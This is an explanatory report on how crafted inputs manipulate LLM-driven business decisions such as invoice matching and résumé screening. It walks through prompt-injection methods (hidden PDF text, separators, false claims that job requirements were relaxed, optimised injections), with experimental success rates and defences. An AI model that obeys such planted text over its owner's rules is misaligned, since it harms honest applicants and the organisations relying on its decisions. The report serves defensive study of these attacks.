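# Manipulating AI-driven business decisions through crafted inputs: attacks, failures, safeguards and audit

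## What is an AI-driven workflow, and what is the integrity of its decisions?

An AI-driven workflow is a business process in which a model's output decides, or strongly shapes, what happens to a case, such as a job application, an insurance claim, a complaint, a post reported by another user, or a bill. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue any text it receives. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an audit of résumé screening by LLMs, lists some of the work that organisations already give these models: checking contracts against guidelines, reconciling supplier invoices, summarising the history of IT incidents, and screening applicants. In each case, the organisation acts on the model's output.

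People outside the organisation write much of what these models read. An applicant writes the résumé, a supplier writes the invoice, and a claimant writes the account of the accident. Each has a stake in the outcome and can tailor the document to the model. An adversarial input is material that someone crafts and submits to a workflow to change its decision in a way the organisation would reject if it knew. Such an input attacks the workflow's decision integrity. A decision has integrity when it is based on true evidence, applies the authorised rule, is made or changed only by those entitled to do so, and is recorded accurately.

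### One invoice, six stages

Suppose a manufacturer orders 40 valves at $355 each, and the supplier emails a PDF invoice for $14,200. The manufacturer's process is an ordinary one in which an LLM compares each invoice with a purchase order and a delivery note. If all three match and the total is under $15,000, the manufacturer pays without human approval. Otherwise, the invoice goes to a clerk. The invoice passes through six stages, and at each one it matters who can write the words and numbers that the model reads.

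1. Intake. The email arrives in the accounts mailbox and software opens a case. The supplier wrote the message, the subject line, the file name and the PDF. The mailbox accepts post from anyone who knows the address, though, so a stranger posing as the supplier could have written all of these.
2. Text extraction. A program turns the PDF into plain text. A PDF can contain text that a person looking at the page would never notice, and the program may pick it up along with the rest. The supplier therefore controls two versions of the invoice: the one a clerk would see on a screen and the one that reaches the model.
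3. Model judgement. The model receives one long text, which contains the company's instructions, the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery note and perhaps some notes on past dealings with the supplier. Finance staff wrote the instructions, a buyer wrote the purchase order, and a warehouse worker wrote the delivery note. Only the finance staff have any say over the payment rule, but nothing in the model enforces that. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), which compares AI agents with conventional computers, describes a document as entering the model's context "with the same authority as the user's instruction". The model returns a verdict, "match", and an amount, 14,200.
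4. Rule or threshold. Ordinary program code checks that the verdict is "match" and that the amount is below $15,000. A finance manager sets the threshold and no supplier can edit it. Both of the values that the code tests come out of the model, however, so the supplier's words can still affect the result.
5. Action. The payment system sends $14,200 to a bank account. If the account number comes from the company's own register of suppliers, finance staff wrote it. If it comes from the invoice, whoever wrote the invoice has chosen where the money goes.
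6. Record. The workflow stores the decision along with a sentence or two of reasons that the model wrote. An auditor may read them next year. The model may read them sooner: if next month's case file includes the supplier's history, any of the supplier's wording that the model copied into this month's record comes back as input.

Untrusted input is any content written by someone who has no authority over the decision rule, even if that person is honest. The valve supplier's invoice is therefore untrusted input. So is the purchase order, because the buyer may order valves but may not change how the company pays for them.

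### Four conditions, and how each one breaks

The condition of true evidence fails if the supplier delivers 28 valves and submits a doctored delivery note for 40. The model still reads the note correctly and applies the right rule, but the company overpays by $4,260.

If a line in the invoice states that this supplier no longer needs a purchase order, and the model follows it, the model is no longer applying the authorised rule. This is prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow the instructions of whoever wrote the text instead of the organisation's.

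A decision lacks an authorised actor if a purchasing clerk, who may look at invoices but may not approve exceptions, asks the workflow to skip the delivery check and it does. This breach cannot be detected from the wording of the request alone. Roy and colleagues point out that in hiring, a request to waive a mandatory qualification is an attack when an ordinary evaluator makes it but a valid exception when an authenticated administrator does. Refusing every such request would block legitimate exceptions, while granting every one would leave the rule with no effect. They distinguish interpreting evidence from changing a rule. Recognising that an unusual career history satisfies a requirement is part of evaluating a candidate, but waiving the requirement takes authority.

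The record is unfaithful if the workflow pays without a delivery note but logs that all three documents agreed, even if the payment was correct. Roy and colleagues tested manipulated résumé screening and found contradictions between the decision, the assessment of each qualification and the stated reasons. Some of these contradictions appeared in cases where the final decision had not changed.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give part of this idea a mathematical form. Let *q* be the task, *d* the untrusted material that the model must read, and *J(q, d)* the decision it reaches. Someone now adds content *δ* to that material. The addition counts as task-irrelevant if the true answer, the one a correct reasoner would reach, stays the same. The property they call Judgment Integrity requires that, for every task-irrelevant *δ*,

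$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d).$$

Neither praise for the supplier's reliability nor a hidden command should change the invoice decision. The doctored delivery note is harder to classify, because 28 valves still arrived, but a flawless reasoner would now conclude something different from these papers. If the standard is the truth, the equation requires the model to detect a forgery that it may have no means of detecting. If the standard is what a flawless reasoner would conclude, the equation doesn't cover forgery, and a model can satisfy it perfectly and still overpay. Under either standard, true evidence has to be a separate condition, and most of the checking has to happen outside the model, which here means that someone has to count the valves.

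### Integrity in information security

Information security has long had confidentiality, availability and integrity as its three basic goals. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, and availability means that a system works when people need it. Integrity means that information is correct and that only authorised people change it, in authorised ways. A competitor who gets hold of the valve price has breached confidentiality, and someone who floods the accounts mailbox until it stops working has attacked availability. The doctored delivery note is an attack on integrity, which costs the company $4,260 even though no secret leaks and every system stays up.

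The classic account of integrity in business comes from David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), they argued that computer security had taken its priorities from the armed forces, which worried most about disclosure, while companies worried more about fraud and error. That October, computing societies and US government bodies responded by sponsoring a workshop, documented in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

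Clark and Wilson based their model on practices that bookkeepers had used long before computers. One is the well-formed transaction, in which staff can change the ledger only through set procedures that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, an entry in one account needs a matching entry in another. Another practice is separation of duty, which divides a process among several people so that none of them can complete a fraud alone. Their example was a purchase, with separate steps for authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice and authorising payment. The model also requires any procedure that takes in outside data to either convert it into valid data or reject it, for every possible input. The model assumes that the records describe something real. *Commercial Security*, an account of the model on the website of Cambridge's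 computer laboratory, gives the example of a stock list, which a company can check by counting the actual stock.

The invoice workflow takes its three documents from three different sources, in line with Clark and Wilson's separation of duty. This separation is weaker than it appears because a single model reads all three together, so the supplier's document can influence how the model interprets the other two. Clark and Wilson's rule about outside data is harder to satisfy. No one can guarantee that an LLM reading free text will handle every possible input properly, as a programmer can for a form with an amount field and a date field. The principles are still in use. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) adapts separation of duty to AI agents by requiring at least two independent parties to back a low-trust memory before it can gain authority.

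A second classic idea explains why a model with the power to pay is a tempting target. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no right to write to it, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

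Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which it was using for each job. No single line of code was at fault. Checking for the billing file's name would have helped little, because the directory held other sensitive files and more would be added. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, so the trick fails.

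The invoice model is such a deputy because it reads the supplier's words and acts with the company's power to pay. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called LLMs "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. An LLM only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has no separate categories for data and instructions. He argues that designers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with an LLM, so an LLM may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

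The analogy is imperfect because Tymshare's compiler did not need the user's views on the billing file, whereas the invoice model has to read the supplier's claims, and those claims should affect its decision. Qu and colleagues likewise observe that agents in general are open to influence because they have to read data in order to decide. Something like Hardy's capabilities could stop a supplier from choosing the bank account, but it could not determine how much weight the model should give a persuasive cover letter.

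### Who would attack, and with what knowledge

| Attacker | What they can write | What they know | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Résumé, form, attachments | The public advert or policy, and tips from other applicants | An interview, a loan, a payout |
| Supplier | Invoices, emails, product descriptions | The order, and how the buyer handled every earlier invoice | Faster or larger payment |
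| Competitor | Reviews, complaints and reports about a rival | The market, but little about the workflow | A contract or sale that the rival loses |
| Outsider | Whatever an open mailbox, form or web page accepts; posts from a stolen account | Public or stolen information | Money, disruption, a political effect |
| Insider | Internal notes, requests to the workflow, sometimes its instructions | The rule, the threshold and who checks | A kickback, a favour for a friend |

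These people probably differ more in knowledge than in skill. An applicant typically gets one attempt and no explanation of the result. A supplier bills every month and sees which invoices go through quickly, so it can gradually learn how the workflow behaves. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts may give early warning to an organisation that logs them. An insider who already knows the rule may leave no failed attempts. These people can also work together, as when a buyer who takes kickbacks tells the valve supplier that human approval starts at $15,000.

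### What does not count as manipulation

If the model misreads a smudged 40 as 46, that is an honest error, because nobody arranged the smudge. If a screening model rates equal candidates differently according to their names, that is bias. Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias in the four models they tested, though several earlier audits they cite reported racial and gender disparities. Honest errors and bias can do as much harm as an attack, but nobody crafted an input, so looking for a culprit will not help. However, a supplier who notices that the model misreads a certain layout and deliberately switches to it has turned an honest error into an adversarial input, even though the model has not changed.

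Attackers can also use prompt injection to steal data. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward all the user's files to a stranger. The main damage in this case is to confidentiality rather than integrity.

Legitimate self-presentation is the hardest to separate from manipulation. Career advisers tell applicants to describe their real experience in the vocabulary of the advert, and few employers mind, but most would object if an applicant hid the same vocabulary in white text on a white page. The test of what the organisation would reject if it knew settles both of these cases, but it helps less with cases between them. Qu and colleagues give the example of a paper under review that describes itself as widely regarded by leading experts as the best work in its field. The sentence is in plain view, and authors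 have long praised their own work. An organisation can reasonably require its model to ignore the boast, but it is badly placed to accuse the author of an attack if it has never told people what it counts as manipulation.

### The false tweet of April 2013

These problems did not begin with language models. At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account falsely announced two explosions in the White House and an injury to President Obama. The US Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* later attributed the takeover to that group, which professed support for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.93% in three minutes and briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency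 looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). An AP reporter disowned the message on Twitter just after 1:10, and prices recovered about as fast as they had dropped.

Accounts differ on whether humans or programs sold first. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, reported that a program scanning for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" set off the fall, although regulators had not identified the firm behind it. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, cites the market analyst Eric Hunsader, who found that the first high-frequency trading firms took 15 seconds to react. Because their programs respond within milliseconds, Hunsader concluded that humans probably made the first trades and algorithms then joined in. The programs were proprietary, which makes causal claims difficult, according to *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, a scholarly study of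 the episode. Automated trading seems to have reacted to the hoax and deepened the fall, but the evidence does not establish that a machine reading the tweet started it.

The best data come from the Toronto Stock Exchange. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) compared brokers with fast-trading clients to brokers with slower ones. In the moments after the tweet, the faster group gained about 0.79 Canadian dollars per second per broker on the slower group. The fast traders cancelled their outdated offers before anyone could accept them, then got to the front of the queue at the new prices, and slower traders bore the cost.

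Three of the four conditions of decision integrity held throughout. The trading programs applied their owners' rules, the firms were entitled to trade, and nothing suggests that the exchanges misrecorded the sales. The fourth condition failed because the evidence was false. The hoax also reached programs that followed only prices, through the fall in the market.

Some firms escaped because, as Rogow describes, their trading systems compared the tweet with other verified sources, the location of related tweets and wider market moves, found no confirmation, and stopped trading automatically. The tweet was easy to check because the message never appeared on AP's own news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* noted. A week later, the chairman of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Gensler (2013), said in *Statement of Chairman Gary Gensler before the Technology Advisory Committee*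 that false information had caused runs in the markets of the late 19th century, and that he hoped to publish a paper on risk controls for automated trading within two months.

The 2013 hackers could feed false news to a keyword-scanning program, but no tweet could have changed its trading rule. An LLM receives its rules and its evidence as the same kind of text, so anyone who writes a document it reads can try to change either.

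## How do instructions hidden in a document change a model's judgement?

Suppose a company asks an LLM to rate job applicants, and one résumé contains a sentence telling the model what rating to give. This is instruction injection, the kind of prompt injection that tells a model what to do or conclude. The sentence adds nothing about the applicant's skills or experience, but it can still raise the rating because of how the model receives text.

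### One sequence of tokens

Like the valve supplier's invoice, the résumé reaches the model in the same prompt as the company's instructions, as a single sequence of tokens. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, from that token and the ones before it. It uses these numbers to predict the next token, and repeats this until it has written a rating, with no step that checks who wrote which words.

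Developers use special tokens called role markers to label each block of text as the system's instructions, a user's message, or the output of a tool such as a web search. They train the model to give the system's instructions priority over user messages, and to use tool output as information without ever obeying instructions in it. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, so their effect depends entirely on training.

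In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that how a text sounded had more influence than its role marker on how four models internally represented its source. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from a model's internal representation. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the trace left by the marker. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If markers alone determined the representation, the probe should have classed these messages as tool output. Across the four models, it put the probability that they were user text at 76% to 88%, and the probability that they were tool output at no more than 20%.

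Besides style, a plain statement about who wrote a passage shifted how the model represented it, even though anyone can write such a statement. The later a piece of text came in the sequence, the less the model represented it as system instructions, and inserting real system markers made no difference.

This confusion predicted what the models did. In 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues planted the same command in web pages that an AI agent had been asked to summarise, varying only the framing around it. The agent carried out the command 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most. The command was to leak a file, so the experiment doesn't directly measure biased ratings, but a screening model also has to decide whose instructions to follow.

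A second experiment suggests that planted text does not need a persuasive argument to influence a model. Ye and colleagues gave models harmful requests accompanied by text that imitated a trusted source. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). When the researchers rephrased the text to remove the imitation but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

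A model can also resist an attack without identifying the source of the instruction, if it recognises the pattern from similar attacks in training. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly work this way, which would explain why models do well on published tests but fail against attackers who keep rewording their instructions. Their probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the evidence from inside these models may not apply to the largest systems.

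Hidden instructions resemble SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a surname, and the database runs them. David C explains that programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database can never treat the surname as a command. He sees no equivalent for LLMs, and he warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

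Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, expresses the vulnerability as a condition on the prompt. If *I* is the region that holds trusted instructions, an attack requires

$$\exists\, t \subseteq \text{candidate text} : t \subseteq I,$$

meaning that some part *t* of the candidate's text ends up in that region. Barach's remedy is to fence the résumé off with markers and tell the model that everything inside is data. In Barach's benchmark the fence stopped every attack, but the screener was a simulation programmed to follow only commands outside the fence. In a real LLM, as the probe experiments show, the boundary of *I* depends partly on how the text sounds, and the applicant controls that.

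### The page and the extracted text

An applicant who plants an instruction usually wants the model to read it and the recruiter to miss it. Barach describes these as two constraints on the attacker, whose text has to survive extraction from the file and stay invisible on the page. The second constraint applies only if a person opens the file.

A PDF can show a person one text and give a language model another. It contains commands that draw shapes at particular positions on a page. Separately, it can record which letters those shapes represent, so that people can search the document, copy from it or listen to it through a screen reader. A viewer follows the drawing commands, while a text extractor uses the record of letters, and the PDF standard does not require the two to agree. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that this was a reasonable design,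 since the format is older than the practice of feeding documents to language models.

Liu and Ming searched systematically for places where the two paths can diverge and confirmed 25, in four families:

- The file declares that a visible word stands for different text, and the extractor reports the declared text.
- The file contains text that the viewer does not show, because of its colour, size, position or display settings, but that the extractor still returns.
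- The words are all visible, but the extractor reads them in a different order from a person. In a two-column invoice, for example, this could attach a price to the wrong item.
- The file omits details about a font, and the extractor guesses the letters wrongly while the page looks normal.

Only the second family hides anything, so a filter that looks for hidden text misses the other three. Ordinary résumé attacks are much simpler. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists text in the background colour, minute type, text placed off the page or behind other elements, and layers that extractors read but viewers do not display. Common PDF editors can produce all of these. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes web page comments that are not displayed but reach the model in the raw text. It also cites studies in which hidden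 text in academic manuscripts changed the scores and written feedback of LLM reviewers.

In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services, including those running GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, on 25 discrepancies between the text a reader sees in a document and the text the model receives. They planted harmless false statements, not commands. On each service, between 12 and 21 of the discrepancies altered the model's answer in at least one of ten attempts. When they removed the discrepancies but left the visible pages unchanged, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content. The test shows that a document can present one text to the reader and another to the model, but not whether the model would obey a hidden command.

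The software that converts the file affected the outcome more than the model did. A company could therefore become more exposed by changing its PDF converter, even if it kept the same model. Turning each page into an image for the model to read can reduce this risk, because the model then sees what a person sees. However, Liu and Ming found that in one commercial web service, this protection worked for short PDFs but hidden content still reached the model in longer ones, apparently because the service had switched back to text extraction.

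### Hand-written and optimised attacks

Attackers write most published attacks by hand, guessing what might divert a model, putting it in ordinary language and trying it. Zhang and colleagues describe a common structure in which the attacker's instruction follows a separator, a passage meant to detach the model from its original task. Some separators are instructions to disregard the preceding text, and others are false statements that the task is already complete. The simplest attacks have no separator. Because these attacks rely on behaviour that many models share, the attacker does not need to know which model the company uses.

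An optimised attack replaces guesswork with a search. The attacker chooses the output *y\** that the model should produce, such as a top rating, and looks for added text *δ* that makes this output as likely as possible. If *I* is now the company's instructions and *d* the honest document, the search tries to find

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p\,(y^{*} \mid I,\; d \oplus \delta),$$

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the chosen output, and ⊕ means inserting the text into the document. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which changes to *δ* will help. Someone without a copy can submit many versions and compare the results, and a few methods need no contact with the target at all. The text that comes out of such a search is often meaningless to a person, so it would have to be hidden.

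A hidden instruction's effect depends on what it tries to change as well as its wording. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two hand-written attacks on models that compare search results. One tells the model to choose the attacker's document. The other redefines relevance so that the attacker's document fits best. When Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, compared two documents, redefining relevance reversed its choice in 3% of trials. The same attack succeeded in 95% of trials on the much larger Qwen3-32B and 100% on GPT-4.1-mini. Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, perhaps because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. But the trend was uneven, and the smallest Qwen3 model reversed its choice in 75% of trials.

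Yin and colleagues found that Flan-T5, an older type of model that reads the whole input in both directions before it writes, was far more resistant to attacks. Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time when it had to pick one document. But it could not produce a valid ranked list even without an attack, so a company could not simply substitute it for a modern ranker. They also found that injected text often worked better at the end of a document than at the beginning, although the difference varied with the model and the type of comparison.

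The effect of injected text is hard to predict because it varies with the wording and the model. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) describes a system where one model repeatedly rewrites a web page while another judges whether the page's product has risen in an LLM's recommendations. Statements that the product already ranked highly generally did better than commands to rank it highly, though how much better depended on the model. An injection can also backfire, as in *The Injection Paradox* (2026), where an instruction hidden in one of 40 documents made GPT models recommend a brand more often but Claude models recommend it less often. An applicant who copies an injection from the internet usually does not know which kind of model will read it.

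### Ten résumés and one added sentence

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, compared the effects of praise and instructions in a controlled hiring experiment. They gave an LLM a real advert for an IT support specialist and ten synthetic résumés, and asked it to rank all ten with no ties. They then added one sentence to one résumé and repeated the ranking. The sentence either praised the candidate in general terms (descriptive) or told the model to rank the candidate first (instructive). Neither version mentioned any new qualification.

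In each round, the researchers shuffled the résumés and placed the sentence at random near the top or bottom of the chosen résumé. They ran 100 rounds for each single-injection set-up, with two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. They recorded the average number of places gained and the success rate (the share of rounds in which the candidate rose at all).

In the equal pools, every candidate had five years of experience, the minimum in the advert. In the mixed pools, five candidates had five years and the other five had ten. The table gives the places gained and the success rate for a single injected résumé, along with the highest possible values.

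| Injected candidate | Sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | Descriptive | 4.16 places, 86.2% | 0.64 places, 7.4% | 4.5 places, 90% |
| Equal pool | Instructive | 4.09 places, 85.4% | 2.36 places, 59.7% | 4.5 places, 90% |
| Mixed pool, 10 years | Descriptive | 1.46 places, 59.2% | 0.11 places, 13.6% | 2 places, 80% |
| Mixed pool, 10 years | Instructive | 1.96 places, 79.0% | 1.03 places, 49.0% | 2 places, 80% |
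| Mixed pool, 5 years | Descriptive | 3.04 places, 41.0% | −0.04 places, 6.8% | 7 places, 100% |
| Mixed pool, 5 years | Instructive | 6.50 places, 93.2% | 2.64 places, 45.6% | 7 places, 100% |

The average rank on a list of ten is 5.5, so the sentence can raise its candidate by at most 4.5 places on average. Its success rate cannot exceed 90%, because one candidate in ten is already first and cannot rise. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the average gain was 4.16 places, or 92% of the maximum, so a single sentence of praise was nearly enough to guarantee first place among equal candidates.

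Praise rarely raised the candidate in GPT-4o-mini's ranking, but the command achieved about half the possible gain. With praise, the candidate rose in only 7.4% of rounds, yet the average gain across all rounds was 0.638 places. The rises must therefore have averaged at least 0.638 ÷ 0.074, or about 8.6 places, which took the candidate from near the bottom of the list to near the top.

The ceilings for the mixed pools are based on the assumption that, without an injection, the model ranks all five of the more experienced candidates first. Those candidates then start at an average rank of 3 and can rise by at most two places on average, while the others start at an average rank of 8 and can rise by seven. The more experienced candidates' gains are therefore small partly because they had little room to rise. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and the instructive sentence, both groups' gains came close to their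 ceilings.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality, and that weaker candidates can "occasionally" overtake stronger ones near a decision threshold. The drop in average effectiveness appears in three of the four combinations of model and injected sentence. The exception is DeepSeek-V3.2 with the instructive sentence, where the average gain across both groups was 4.23 places, slightly more than the 4.09 in the equal pool.

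"Occasionally" also understates the effect for that combination. A gain of 6.50 places out of a possible seven means the less experienced candidate usually finished at or near the top, ahead of all five people with twice the experience. Praise worked less often for these candidates, in 41% of rounds, but when it worked, they rose at least 7.4 places on average. Since nobody starts lower than tenth, their average finish in those rounds was between first and third.

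A hidden instruction to put a weaker candidate first can make them rank above a stronger one because it competes with the company's instruction to rank by merit. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the evidence about experience no longer matters. If the instruction only added a small bonus to the candidate's score, five extra years of experience would often outweigh it. Praise is closer to evidence, which may be why the difference in experience reduced its effect so much.

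The experiment isolates the effect of one sentence well, but its numbers do not carry over directly to real hiring. The résumés shared a template and differed mainly in years of experience, so there was unusually little else to outweigh a sentence of praise. The experiment covered one job, ten candidates and two models that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers put the sentences directly into the model's input, so file conversion could not remove them and recruiters could not spot them. They measured only positions in a ranking, not whether candidates were shortlisted, interviewed or offered a job.

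### When many candidates inject

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés at once, using 30 rounds per set-up. In the equal pool, the advantage shrank as more candidates used the sentence (the saturation effect). With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained it. GPT-4o-mini showed the same decline with the instructive sentence, but praise gave candidates little advantage with that model to begin with.

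Part of the decline is unavoidable, because only one candidate can be first. Suppose the sentence works perfectly and *k* of the ten candidates use it. They fill the top *k* places, with an average rank of (*k* + 1)/2, so their average gain is

$$5.5 - \frac{k+1}{2} = \frac{10-k}{2}.$$

This comes to 4.5 places for one injector, 2.5 for five, one for eight and none for ten.

However, competition for places cannot explain the whole fall in the success rate. If the sentence still worked perfectly when eight candidates used it, about two-thirds of them would rise at least one place by passing someone who had not. A success rate near zero suggests that the model largely stopped responding to the sentence when most of the résumés contained it. Baxi and colleagues similarly write that the text no longer sets a candidate apart.

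When manipulation is widespread, each cheat benefits less, but their description of screening as more resilient overlooks the honest candidates. In a strict ranking, every place one candidate gains is a place another loses. If five of ten candidates use a perfectly effective sentence, they gain 2.5 places each on average, and the five who abstain lose as many. The abstainers are safe only if the model ignores the sentence, which in these experiments happened only when nearly everyone used it.

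*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a harsher version of this problem in product search. The experimenters asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing products and varied how many of the product pages contained an attack. An honest seller did better by attacking too, however many rivals already were. Yet when all four attacked, each product was recommended less often than when none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. All the sellers can lose because a search engine may decline to recommend any of them, whereas Baxi and colleagues' ranker always had to put someone first.

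### Changing the job instead of the candidate

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of attack on more realistic material. They collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job adverts from 14 fields, matched candidates to plausible jobs, and used 150 of the pairs. Models rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if it raised the rating.

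Mu and colleagues used four types of added text. One was a direct instruction to rate the candidate well, and another, which they call job manipulation, was a claim that the employer had relaxed the requirements for the post. The other two, hidden keywords and invented work experience, are mainly data injection, which works without giving the model instructions. The researchers placed each type in four positions: the beginning and end of the profile's "About" section, fields such as the candidate's name or location, and the end of the résumé.

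Job manipulation was the most effective type for most models. It succeeded in 97.5% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, against 12.6% for the direct instruction and 6.6% for hidden keywords. With the open model Qwen3 8B, answering without a reasoning step, it succeeded in 81.2%. This fits the findings of Ye and colleagues about authority. A note about the requirements sounds like something an employer would write, and a model that accepts it can then compare the candidate with the job correctly, but by a standard that the applicant has substituted for the authorised rule.

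Models that reasoned before answering usually resisted the attacks better. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in about 95% of cases with minimal reasoning and roughly 20% with high reasoning. The 95% figure calls for some caution because it hardly changed with the type or position of the attack, which is odd if the content of the text moved the ratings. Mu and colleagues suggest that training makes GPT-5 models too eager to be helpful when the output looks harmless, but their experiment does not test that explanation.

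A higher rating is not necessarily wrong, because people also disagree about who suits a job. Three annotators with hiring experience labelled 61 of the pairs, and all three agreed on a simple yes or no in only 25. Errors are easier to identify among the candidates all three rejected, although this group was small, with only about 19 pairs. The models rated 5.3% of these candidates as potential or strong matches without an attack, and 42.2% with one, when averaged over the models and the types of text.

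Mu and colleagues then tried two defences. The simpler one adds a line to the company's instructions telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other, Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation (FIDS), retrains the model on 10,000 general conversations with unrelated instructions inserted, so that it learns to point out the foreign instruction instead of following it. The figures below are averages over the four positions, and the last column gives the share of candidates accepted when there was no attack.

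| Defence | Attack success | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Added line | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| FIDS | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The added line cut attack success by 10.1 percentage points, FIDS by 15.4, and the two together by 26.3. The defences also hurt many honest applicants. With both in place, acceptances fell by 19.4 points, so about 42% of the people whom the undefended model would have accepted were no longer accepted. Given how little the annotators agreed, some of those lost acceptances may have been mistakes, but a company could not tell which ones from these figures.

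Adding a line that told the model to reject cheats barely reduced the success rate of job manipulation, from 80.9% to 80.7%. Such an instruction helps only if the model recognises the cheating, which it doesn't do when it mistakes the false requirements for the employer's own. FIDS alone lowered the success rate to 54.6%, and FIDS combined with the added line lowered it to 41.1%.

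## Can a decision be steered without any instruction?

The defences that Mu and colleagues tested depend on the model detecting that someone other than its owner is trying to direct it. But a document can change a decision without giving the model any instructions. The model follows its owner's instructions, applies the authorised rule, and still reaches a result the owner would reject. An attacker can do this by hiding content from human readers (data injection), misstating the facts (forged evidence), or raising whatever the model measures without improving the underlying quality (criterion gaming).

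### Data injection

Data injection is content without instructions that a machine reads but a person looking at the document does not see. The usual example is a résumé that repeats the job advert's list of skills in white text, so that a model asked to look for those skills finds them. The trick is older than LLM screening, since it works on any software that counts or compares words. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 paper on PDF attacks against academic conferences' submission process. Phishers exploit a similar weakness when they pad emails with harmless text to get them past a filter.

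Hidden keywords can be true or false. Even if the applicant knows every program on the hidden list, the recruiter who opens the file can't see the words that led to the rating. She can't ask about them at interview, and the reasons the model records will cite skills that don't appear on the visible page.

Picture descriptions are a harder case. A PDF can include a written description of each image, which screen readers read aloud to blind people and some text extractors pick up. Sighted recruiters don't see these descriptions, and they contain no instructions, so they fit the definition exactly. No employer will mind if a graphic designer's description says only that the image is a poster, but most would probably object if it also listed eight design programs. A description that names just the program she used to make the poster falls in between, because it is true and relevant but invisible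 to most recruiters. A practical test is whether the employer would want to change the rating after seeing the extracted text next to the page. By that test, naming the one program is probably harmless.

### Forged evidence

Forged evidence is a false image, receipt or record that the model reads correctly but that misstates the facts. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm briefing, explains that forgers have many opportunities because banks accept photos of cheques, employers reimburse photographed receipts, and insurers pay on pictures of damaged cars, all without examining the original. Image generators can now fabricate such pictures convincingly.

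Allianz UK (2026) describes a case in which fraudsters took a photo of a van from its owner's business page on social media and used AI to add a crack to the front bumper. They then claimed for an accident that never happened, with a false repair invoice for about £1,000. The claim should pass a model's checks that the photo shows a cracked bumper and that the invoice fits the damage. Allianz exposed the fraud by finding the original photo. In another case, a claimant wanted £80,000 for flood damage to a kitchen that had never flooded. Investigators found that the repair invoices were fake, then noticed that the pictured water had inconsistent ripples and reflections that did not match the cabinets.

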